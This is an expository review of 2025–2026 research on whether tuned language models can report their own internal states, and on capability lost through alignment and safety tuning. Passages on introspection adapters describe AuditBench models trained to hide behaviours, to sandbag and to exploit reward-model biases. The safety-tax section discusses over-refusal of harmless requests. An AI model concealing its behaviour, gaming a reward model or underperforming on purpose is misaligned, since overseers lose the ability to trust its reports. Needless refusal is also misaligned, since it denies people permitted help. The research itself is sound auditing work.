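Reading a model's internal states requires access to its weights and a lot of work, so it would be convenient if the model could describe them itself. A tuned model's fluent talk about its thoughts and motives is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because pre-training text is full of people describing their inner lives and the model can produce similar descriptions of itself. Even a true description may tell us little. For example, a model that developers have trained to call itself a transformer-based language model is correct, but it would give the same answer whatever was happening inside it.

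Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a self-report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. That influence must run through the network's internal states, because a model that infers its condition by rereading its own replies uses only information available to any reader. The model must also have registered the state before putting it into words. Suppose someone stimulates a model towards the word "love" and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love". The stimulation caused an accurate report, but the model may have registered nothing about itself until it wrote the word. Lindsey doesn't test this last condition directly, but asks questions that a model shouldn't be able to answer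 just because it has become more likely to say a particular word.

A model trained on descriptions of its own behaviour may learn to recite them, and may go on reciting them after its behaviour has changed. To rule this out, researchers have to compare its reports with its current behaviour as well as with the descriptions in its training data.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tests for introspection by putting a known concept into a model's internal states and asking about it. The test has four steps:

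1. Record the model's internal state at one layer just before it replies to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average state for other words. The difference is a vector $v$ that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
3. On those trials, add the vector to the states at that layer: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. On the others, change nothing.
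4. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

The researcher knows the right answer on every trial, which is rare in tests of self-knowledge. Trials without an injection are essential because a model that always answered "yes" would be right on every trial with one.

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.1 from 2025, on 50 concepts. A reply passed if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, passing about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. The released models gave no false positives in 100 control trials.

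The model still usually failed. Weak injections often went undetected, and strong ones made the replies incoherent. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Successful replies contained details that the experiment can't confirm, such as how the thought felt. Opus 4.1 also depended heavily on being told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept.

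An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. In 2025, Victor Godet did find an increase in Mistral-22B, and it was about as large for questions like whether 1 + 1 = 3 as for questions about injections. But he also found that the model detected injections more often than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers. A bias towards "yes" may therefore explain part of the effect in some models, but not all of it.

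In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply to an unrelated question, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 called the reply an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" into the model's internal states before the reply, it accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal states and not only on the conversation. Someone able to edit those states could also cause a model to give a false account of what it had intended.

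### What preference tuning adds

Lindsey also tested some base models, which raised fairly many false alarms and never did better than chance. Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, measured OLMo-3.1-32B at its published checkpoints in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) to find out which stage of post-training makes the difference. Their main score is discrimination, the rate of claimed detections with an injection minus the rate without one. A model that claims to detect a thought 40% of the time in both cases scores zero.

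They also trained small adapters on 5,000 of OLMo's preference pairs to find out which part of preference tuning matters. The table shows discrimination in percentage points, and how often a model both claimed to detect an injected thought and named it correctly.

| Model | Discrimination | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| Official checkpoint after instruction tuning | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Official checkpoint after DPO | +9.8 | 3.5% |
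| Instruction-tuned, then small-scale DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| The same, with preferences shuffled | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| The same, with preferences reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |
| Instruction-tuned, then more tuning on the preferred answers only | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| Base model, then small-scale DPO | +8.4 | 2.4% |

After instruction tuning, OLMo claimed to detect an injected thought more often when there was none than when there was one. DPO was the first stage to bring false alarms down to about zero. With so few false alarms, a score of +9.8 means the model detected roughly one injection in ten. Correct naming improved by less than 2 points, so DPO mainly taught the model to answer "no" when no thought had been injected.

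The effect seems to depend on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, since the preferred answers alone didn't help. A different loss that also contrasts the two answers worked as well as DPO (+14.3). The subject of the data mattered much less. Macar and colleagues removed each of eight subject areas in turn, including safety, and discrimination stayed between +8.3 and +14.2. Ordinary preference data can therefore produce the effect without being about introspection, though the researchers don't know how.

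The evidence from Gemma 3 27B is much weaker. The official tuned model scored +38.2 and the base model −2.7, but small-scale DPO on the base model reached only +4.6 at best, closing about 18% of the gap. Macar and colleagues suggest that Google's full recipe includes stages or data they couldn't reproduce, but they did not test this further. Skipping instruction tuning may have reduced Gemma's score, as it did for OLMo, which fell from +14.4 to +8.4. The small number of pairs is a less likely explanation, because 5,000 were enough for OLMo to beat its own official DPO checkpoint. The result was also sensitive to β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They tried three values on Gemma, and the one that worked best for OLMo gave −4.9. DPO therefore explains the change in OLMo well, but the source of most of Gemma's ability has not been identified.

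Macar and colleagues found how the official Gemma model arrives at its answer. Some features in its later layers, which they call gates, promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates a very large number of weaker features just after the layer where it enters, and together these suppress the gates. Resetting the strongest gates to their normal activity during injections reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers copied the gates' activity from injection trials into trials without one, the model reported detecting a thought up to 25% of the time. The main gate responds much less to injections in the base model, which fits the finding that post-training teaches a default "no".

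Post-training can also hide the ability. Tuned models often learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, which probably suppresses true reports along with false ones. Removing the direction in Gemma's internal states that drives refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The same change had a negligible average effect on OLMo at that strength.

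Direct training worked even better. Macar and colleagues added a single vector to Gemma's internal states on every trial and trained it so that the model would correctly report 400 injected concepts. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by 75 percentage points and correct naming by 55, with no false alarms. Because the vector is the same on every trial, it can't by itself indicate which trials contain an injection, so the model must already have had most of the mechanism for these reports.

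The false-alarm rate of zero holds only for trials numbered 1 to 10, the range the researchers used. They found that some higher numbers set off false reports. "Trial 30" reliably led Gemma to claim that it had detected a thought about apples. A more basic limitation is that the test concerns tampering, which models don't normally encounter. A model could be good at detecting tampering and still be unable to explain why it rejected a loan application.

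### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to report on something closer to an ordinary decision. They asked a model how its answer would change if a particular cue were removed from the prompt, then removed the cue and checked. This resembles the counterfactual tests for written explanations, but the model has to predict its own answer instead of mentioning a word.

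They started from Qwen3-8B, which was already a tuned model, and recorded its answers with and without the cue. These answers supplied the explanations for training, which never changed afterwards. The training objective has two parts:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)\big]$$

The first part trains the model to give the recorded explanation $e$ when asked the question $q$ about its behaviour. The second keeps the model's ordinary answers close to those of the starting model $p_0$, but only imperfectly, so its behaviour drifts during training and some recorded explanations become false.

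Suppose the starting model answered A to a multiple-choice question when the prompt hinted at A, and B when there was no hint. The explanation recorded in the training data is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model answers B in both cases, the correct explanation is that removing the hint wouldn't change its answer. A model that had only learned to imitate its training data would still predict a change.

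In cases like this, the trained models usually described their current behaviour, although no training example had told them about it.

| Task | Cue | Disagreements resolved towards current behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | A suggested answer | 79% |
| Moral judgments of Reddit posts | A system prompt that changes whose story it seems to be | 82% |
| Refusing or answering requests | A system prompt giving the user's role | 63% |

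On the multiple-choice task, the explanations matched the model's own behaviour about 88% of the time and the starting model's 78.5%. Guo and colleagues call this effect introspective coupling.

A high score could be misleading if the model's behaviour had merely become easier to predict. To check, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B to explain the trained model's behaviour. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, less often than the trained model, so the trained model could explain its own behaviour better than a similar model could after training on examples of it. Always predicting "no change" doesn't explain the trained model's score either, because it was good at identifying both changes and non-changes.

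They also used activation patching to change the model's internal states. After training, changes that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.20 before training. This suggests that the model uses some of the same computation for both. The evidence was weaker when they compared the explanation with the answer the model gives without the cue, because the correlation then appeared only when they patched in one direction.

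The effect depended on limiting how far the model's behaviour drifted. Without the second part of the objective, behaviour drifted further, and the explanations matched the starting model better than the current one. Guo and colleagues propose that the training explanations must stay mostly true of the model as it changes. In one experiment, they regenerated the explanations at every step and made a chosen share of them false. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were true and disappeared at 60%.

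The 70% figure is unlikely to be a general threshold. When Guo and colleagues replaced Qwen's explanations with ones from a Llama model, the two sets agreed on only 53% of examples. The trained model still described its own behaviour better than that of either source, although its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Coupling also grew stronger at high learning rates, where behaviour drifted far, and disappeared when the researchers trained small adapters instead of large ones. They acknowledge that agreement can't be the whole explanation.

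Coupling could be useful during ordinary post-training because the explanation data doesn't need constant updating. The researchers mixed this data with other material, including real chats, warm and empathetic replies, and blunt refusals. Each mixture changed the model's behaviour, and its explanations changed to match. In another test, the model learned answers to nonsense questions without seeing explanations of them, then explained those answers correctly 90.5% of the time. But each model learned to answer only one kind of question about one kind of cue. Nobody has shown that the skill extends to the open-ended question of why a model gave an answer.

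### Rewarding faithful explanations

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* tackles free-form explanations with reinforcement learning. The researchers insert a random word into a question, or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". An explanation earns a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer, or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. They trained tuned models with 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families on one kind of insertion and tested them on both. These are the phi-CCT scores, the correlation between mentioning an insertion and its having changed the answer:

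| Training | Random words, Llama | Random words, Qwen | Hints, Llama | Hints, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| On random words | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| On hints | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The training clearly worked for the kind of insertion it used, but little of the gain carried over to the other kind. After training on hints, Llama improved somewhat on random words, but Qwen didn't. The paper's text describes this transfer as going from random words to hints, but its table shows the reverse. On two new datasets, training on hints gave scores of 0.25 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, while training on random words gave scores below 0.10 for both.

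The researchers took several precautions against gaming. Half of the insertions in the data changed the answer, so a model that mentioned all or none of them would earn only half of the possible reward. The trained models did not copy more of the prompt, but their explanations became shorter, especially when they left out the insertion.

However, the reward depends only on whether the explanation contains the inserted word. In one of the paper's examples, the question was what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. Adding the word "tutorially" to one option made the model switch to the option about making sure the directions were accurate. After training, the model explained that Remy would give directions without worrying about whether they were accurate or organised in a "tutorially" fashion. This explanation earned the full reward, although it contradicts the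 model's answer and doesn't say that the word affected that answer.

The other weakness is that the researchers identified the influential insertions by testing the model before training. Its decisions may have changed since, and the researchers did not measure by how much. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final scores use the old decisions or the new ones. If they use the old ones, a model could score well by describing what it used to do, which Guo and colleagues designed their comparison to detect.

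### Adapters that report hidden behaviour

A developer may want to know what a model has learned in general, not only why it gave one answer. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune several hundred copies of the tuned model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, giving each a known behaviour. For example, one copy downplays fire risks, and another introduces errors when asked to fix spelling. They then train a single LoRA adapter that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked, and use DPO to train the adapter to favour accurate reports over invented ones. They can attach the finished adapter to a new model fine-tuned from the same original and ask that model the same questions.

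They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that had been trained not to confess them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, but the comparison is fair because the same rule applied to every tool. The gap is modest, though the adapter's training had not included models trained to hide their behaviour in this way.

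Because the researchers know what each test model learned, they can check the reports directly. The main way to game this check is to report common faults regardless of the model, and there is some sign that the adapter does this. It reported deliberate underperformance on tests in 33.0% of responses for two models that have this fault, and in 15.8% of responses for models that behave badly in other ways. A single such report therefore only about doubles the odds that the model has this fault.

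The reports can also omit the most important fact about a model. One test model had learned 52 habits that exploit the biases of a reward model. It reported 2 of them without the adapter and 16 with it, but never reported that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested whether an adapter can report behaviour that was already in the model when the adapter was trained. This is closer to what a developer would want to know about ordinary post-training. Reports were correct 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 22% to 26% when they added the same behaviours after training the adapter. Larger models generally did better. In the Qwen3 family, correct reports of new behaviours rose from 38% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

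### Whether ordinary tuning is enough

Ordinary post-training gives models some self-knowledge. Preference tuning taught OLMo to tell a disturbed internal state from a normal one, though it did not succeed very often. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code could sometimes say that their code was insecure, although nobody had trained them to describe it.

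It doesn't make self-reports reliable, though. Before explanation training, Qwen3-8B correctly described the effect of a cue only 14% to 18% of the time. That figure probably understates the model's self-knowledge, since the test required an exact answer in a set format and the model sometimes misinterpreted what to fill in. But the tuned models in the reinforcement learning study also started with scores close to zero on hints, even though their test allowed free-form explanations.

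For now, models have to be trained directly to report on themselves accurately, and the training works best for the kind of report it rewards. Adding one vector to Gemma produced large gains, which suggests that such training often brings out information the model already has. Other training can suppress that information just as effectively. Two of the AuditBench models did not report their hidden behaviours under direct questioning until researchers attached an adapter.

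## What tuning costs in capability

Gemma 3 27B became much better at reporting injected thoughts once researchers removed the internal direction that drives its refusals. Tuning had hidden the ability without destroying it. Other models that score lower after tuning may also still have the skills they seem to have lost.

The alignment tax is the capability a model loses when developers train it to behave as people want. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces research on it to Amanda Askell and colleagues in 2021. Reports of the tax cover three different problems, all of which a benchmark marks as wrong answers. Suppose a nurse asks a tuned model for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, which its base model could state correctly. The tuned model may have lost that ability and give a wrong figure. It may still be able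 to state the right figure but give only general advice unless the prompt is worded differently. Or it may refuse because questions about doses resemble questions about poisoning, a problem researchers call over-refusal.

The following test separates them:

1. Ask both models each question several times, with the same prompt and sampling settings. Keep the questions that the base model usually gets right and the tuned model usually gets wrong.
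2. Pick out the questions that the tuned model refuses. If it answers correctly once the user explains a harmless purpose, or once researchers suppress its refusals, the problem is over-refusal.
3. Ask the remaining questions again with worked examples and room to reason. If the model now answers correctly, it had the skill and the original prompt didn't bring it out.
4. Tune the model briefly on similar questions that don't give away the missing answers. If it recovers, it had probably kept the skill. It has probably forgotten whatever it still gets wrong, though some untried prompt might have worked.

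*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) counts the questions that go from right to wrong after post-training separately from those that go from wrong to right, because an average can hide forgetting behind new gains. It found that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on base models brought moderate to large gains in maths and logic, with low to moderate forgetting overall. Guessing can also produce changes in both directions. If a model guesses at 400 four-option questions before and after tuning, about 75 will go from right to wrong and another 75 from wrong to right, though it has learned and forgotten nothing. The repetition in step 1 guards against mistaking these chance changes for real ones.

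### Early losses and two remedies

Ouyang and colleagues ran into the tax in 2022 while training InstructGPT. After RLHF, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Their remedy was to keep training on some pre-training text during RLHF, by adding a term to the objective:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

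Here $D_{\text{pre}}$ is the pre-training text and $\gamma$ sets how much it counts. The objective now penalizes changes that make the model worse at predicting ordinary text, even if they raise the reward. This penalty reduced the performance losses on all the tests, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and some reading comprehension. Strengthening the KL penalty instead worked less well, because it lowered the reward and still didn't fully restore reading comprehension. Mixing old training data into new training is called replay, and it requires access to data like the original.

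Model averaging needs no old data. The developer keeps the weights from before and after tuning and takes a weighted average of each pair:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}$$

If a weight was 0.20 before tuning and 0.30 afterwards, the average at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0.25. The developer can try several values of $\alpha$ without training again. Yong Lin and colleagues tested this averaging in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024). *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lin's team found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after RLHF, and that averaging gave the best trade-off of the remedies they compared.

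However, Harmon found that merging models does not reliably reduce forgetting. Both findings could be true, since a method can restore the average score on some benchmarks while the model still gets many questions wrong that it used to get right. Merging also undoes part of the tuning, so a fair test has to compare it with tuning less.

### Whether base models are better at maths

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) report much larger gaps in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* They compared base models with their tuned versions on GSM8K, a grade-school maths benchmark, both with no worked examples and with eight. The table gives the percentage of problems solved for six of the eight pairs whose scores they list.

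| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without examples, the base model scored higher than the tuned model in seven of the eight pairs, by as much as 32.67 points for Llama 3 70B. With eight examples, the base model scored higher in four pairs and the tuned model in the other four, and no gap exceeded 7.4 points.

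Forgetting can't explain most of this. The tuned Llama 3 70B has the same weights in both columns, but it scored 33 points higher when the researchers put eight solved problems in the prompt. The tuned versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 also solved about 95% of the harder problems in Math-500, so they can presumably do grade-school arithmetic. By the test above, these models had the skill, but the prompt didn't elicit it.

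The sampling also favoured the base models. Each model had 20 attempts at a problem and needed only one correct answer. For base models, Munjal and colleagues started each attempt with a different first token, chosen from the 20 most probable. For tuned models, they sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the 20th power. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, the second comes up about once in 3,300 tries, so the 20 attempts are nearly identical. Varied attempts help because a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20.

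The output format also differed. Tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a data format, while base models wrote freely and a small language model extracted the answer. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try the same sampling on both kinds of model, and say they wanted to see whether base models could compete when given a stronger sampling strategy. The base models could, but the comparison doesn't measure what capability tuning removed.

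Grading errors can also make a tuned model look less capable than its base model. On Math-500, the tuned Qwen3 14B scored 10.8 points below its base model with one automatic grader and 0.8 points below with another. One of the graders treated two ways of typesetting ¼ as different numbers.

Tuning most plausibly reduced capability on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations. The gap between tuned and base models remained when the prompt included a worked example, with the tuned Llama 3 70B scoring 42.5% and its base version 61.6%. Scores still depended heavily on the prompt, and adding "Let's think step-by-step" raised the tuned Kimi K2 from 38% to 70%. But MedCalc includes risk and severity scores, which are often small whole numbers that a model could guess by luck in 20 varied attempts. Without examples, Kimi K2's base version led its tuned version by 28 points on diagnosis scores and trailed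 it by 11 on laboratory calculations, which fits this explanation. The results also seem to contain copying errors, because the base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories.

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, found the opposite pattern on a different kind of task. They asked models about American population statistics, such as how common diabetes is among people of a given age and income, and compared the answers with survey data. Overall, across 94 tasks, the tuned model matched or beat its base model in every family they compared, including Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 at 27 billion. Tuned models did worse on some individual tasks, mainly in the DeepSeek and Gemma families.

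This doesn't contradict the maths results, and it is weak evidence that tuning doesn't reduce capability. Models generally did badly on these tasks, and the scoring sets any result worse than a simple baseline to zero. If a base model already scores zero on a task, tuning can't lower its score, even if it destroys knowledge.

### Preference data that does less damage

Further preference tuning can lower a model's benchmark scores even when the prompts and grading stay the same. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, ran DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF (43,835 training pairs). Their general score averages five benchmarks covering knowledge, science questions, instruction following, code and maths. Their alignment score is the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the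 preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one.

| Training pairs | General | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.86 | 61.64 |
| All | 71.51 | 65.40 |
| Random 5% | 74.77 | 64.80 |
| 5% chosen by BALIGN | 76.00 | 66.25 |

Training on all the data lowered general capability by 5.35 points and raised alignment by 3.76. Training on a random 5% of the data produced 84% of the alignment gain with 39% of the capability loss. A developer could therefore avoid most of the loss by training on less data.

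Scores fell by about 10 points on instruction following and 9 on grade-school maths, but by only 2 to 3 on knowledge and science questions. If the model had forgotten facts, its scores on knowledge questions would probably have fallen further. HH-RLHF consists of conversations, so tuning on it may have made the model less likely to follow strict formats or write out its working. Step 3 of the test could check this.

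BALIGN, the researchers' own selection method, gives each pair a risk score based on three features. The most informative is the margin, which measures how strongly the starting model already favours the preferred reply $y_w$ over the rejected reply $y_l$, per token:

$$\text{margin} = a(y_w) - a(y_l), \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a reply, so $a(y)$ is the average log-probability of its tokens under the starting model. If the margin is large and positive, the model already ranks the pair correctly and has little to learn from it, yet DPO keeps widening the gap between the two replies' probabilities. If the margin is large and negative, training has to reverse a strong preference, which takes bigger changes to the model's weights. BALIGN therefore favors pairs with margins near zero. It also avoids pairs whose replies differ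 greatly in length or whose wording resembles general benchmarks.

To test the margin on its own, the researchers sorted the pairs by risk, split them into fifths and trained a separate model on each. Training on the lowest-risk fifth lowered general capability by 0.08 points and raised the alignment score by 3.33. Training on the highest-risk fifth lowered capability by 3.48 points and raised alignment by only 1.75. Every fifth contained the same number of pairs, so the loss of capability depends on which pairs a developer uses as well as how many. Selective DPO, an earlier method that chooses data only for alignment, also used 5% of the pairs. It reached the highest alignment score, 67.28, but lowered general capability by 5.18 points, nearly as much as training on all the pairs.

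BALIGN's advantage over random selection is less certain than it looks in the table. Its general average was 1.23 points higher, but 1.10 of those points came from solving nine more problems on a 164-problem coding test. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama on the harmlessness half of the data instead, the two methods' general scores were almost equal (75.93 and 75.78), while BALIGN's alignment score was 3.8 points higher. The selection may therefore help more by finding useful pairs than by preserving existing skills. The researchers also tuned BALIGN's settings on held-out questions from the same benchmarks, which could inflate the result.

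On the helpfulness data, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct lost 2.31 points from full training, less than half of Llama's loss. A single list of safe pairs probably wouldn't suit every model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that a pair that helps one model may harm another. BALIGN partly accounts for this by computing the margin from the model the developer is about to train.

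### The safety tax in reasoning models

Teaching a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. They tried two datasets. DirectRefusal responses have a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while SafeChain responses have long chains of thought. Reasoning accuracy below is the average over three maths and science benchmarks. The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful test prompts that drew a harmful answer, as judged by a moderation model.

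| Version | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training the model to reason at length had made it give harmful answers far more often. DirectRefusal brought the rate of harmful answers well below its level before that training, but it also left the model worse at reasoning than it had been then. SafeChain lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a point for each point it cut from the rate of harmful answers, and DirectRefusal lowered it by about half a point.

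DirectRefusal probably taught the model to stop reasoning early. All 1,000 examples contained the same kind of brief reasoning, the model was trained on each one five times, and none showed it working through a harmless problem. If so, the model may still have much of its reasoning skill, which researchers could test by making it reason for longer before it answers. Huang and colleagues did not run that test. They write that the trade-off seems unavoidable with this pipeline, in which safety training follows reasoning training, but they tested only supervised fine-tuning on small datasets containing only harmful requests.

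Tuning on SafeChain gave mixed results for two other reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point on a science benchmark, perhaps because another DeepSeek reasoning model had written the SafeChain data and the style was familiar. Its rate of harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on the same benchmark, and its rate of harmful answers did not fall (29.5% before tuning, 30.5% after).

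The harm measure can't detect over-refusal, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues include the test question "what is the f word in spanish?" among their examples. The original model worked out the right word, and the moderation model classified this answer as harmful. Many people would call it a vocabulary question, and training a model to refuse it would make the model less useful for little benefit.

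Even a low rate of over-refusal can produce many mistakes, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 95 of those and 3% of the harmless ones. It then refuses 297 harmless requests, which make up about three-quarters of its refusals. To measure the problem, researchers need harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. They should report the refusal rate on these prompts next to the harm score. Whether a refusal is a mistake also depends on the values the developer wants the model to follow.

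Later work tries to reduce the safety tax by changing the data or the training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes several attempts. RealSafe-R1 uses the best examples of safety reasoning from an existing reasoning model, and R1-ACT uses data that prompts a model to apply the safety knowledge it already has. RPSA freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning and trains the rest of the model to refuse. Another group found a better trade-off with shorter safety reasoning, which suggests that brevity alone did not cause DirectRefusal's problem and that its fixed wording may have mattered more.

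*SAVeR²* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for most of the safety training. After a short round of fine-tuning on safety reasoning, it selects prompts of moderate difficulty and uses several automatic checks to reward the model. It defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if there is no drop. This definition could give the same tax for a model that has stopped reasoning at length and one that has lost the ability to reason, although the first would be much easier to repair.

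### Which losses are known only in small models

The capability loss from DPO on HH-RLHF was measured on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, both already instruction-tuned. The safety tax was measured on three 32-billion-parameter models that share one starting model, and the capability loss from Alignment Pretraining on models with 6.9 billion parameters. These results may not apply to a leading commercial assistant, whose developer can afford far more varied data and can adjust the training recipe when a benchmark score falls.

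Some costs appear in larger models. InstructGPT's capability losses occurred in models with up to 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI found worse calibration after RLHF and a legibility tax in GPT-4-family models. The maths comparisons included models as large as Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, but they mostly showed the effects of prompting and sampling.

Outsiders can't repeat these tests on most leading models because the developers don't release the base versions. Some developers of open models also withhold them. Plečko and colleagues note that Microsoft published the tuned version of Phi-4 but kept the base model private over safety concerns.
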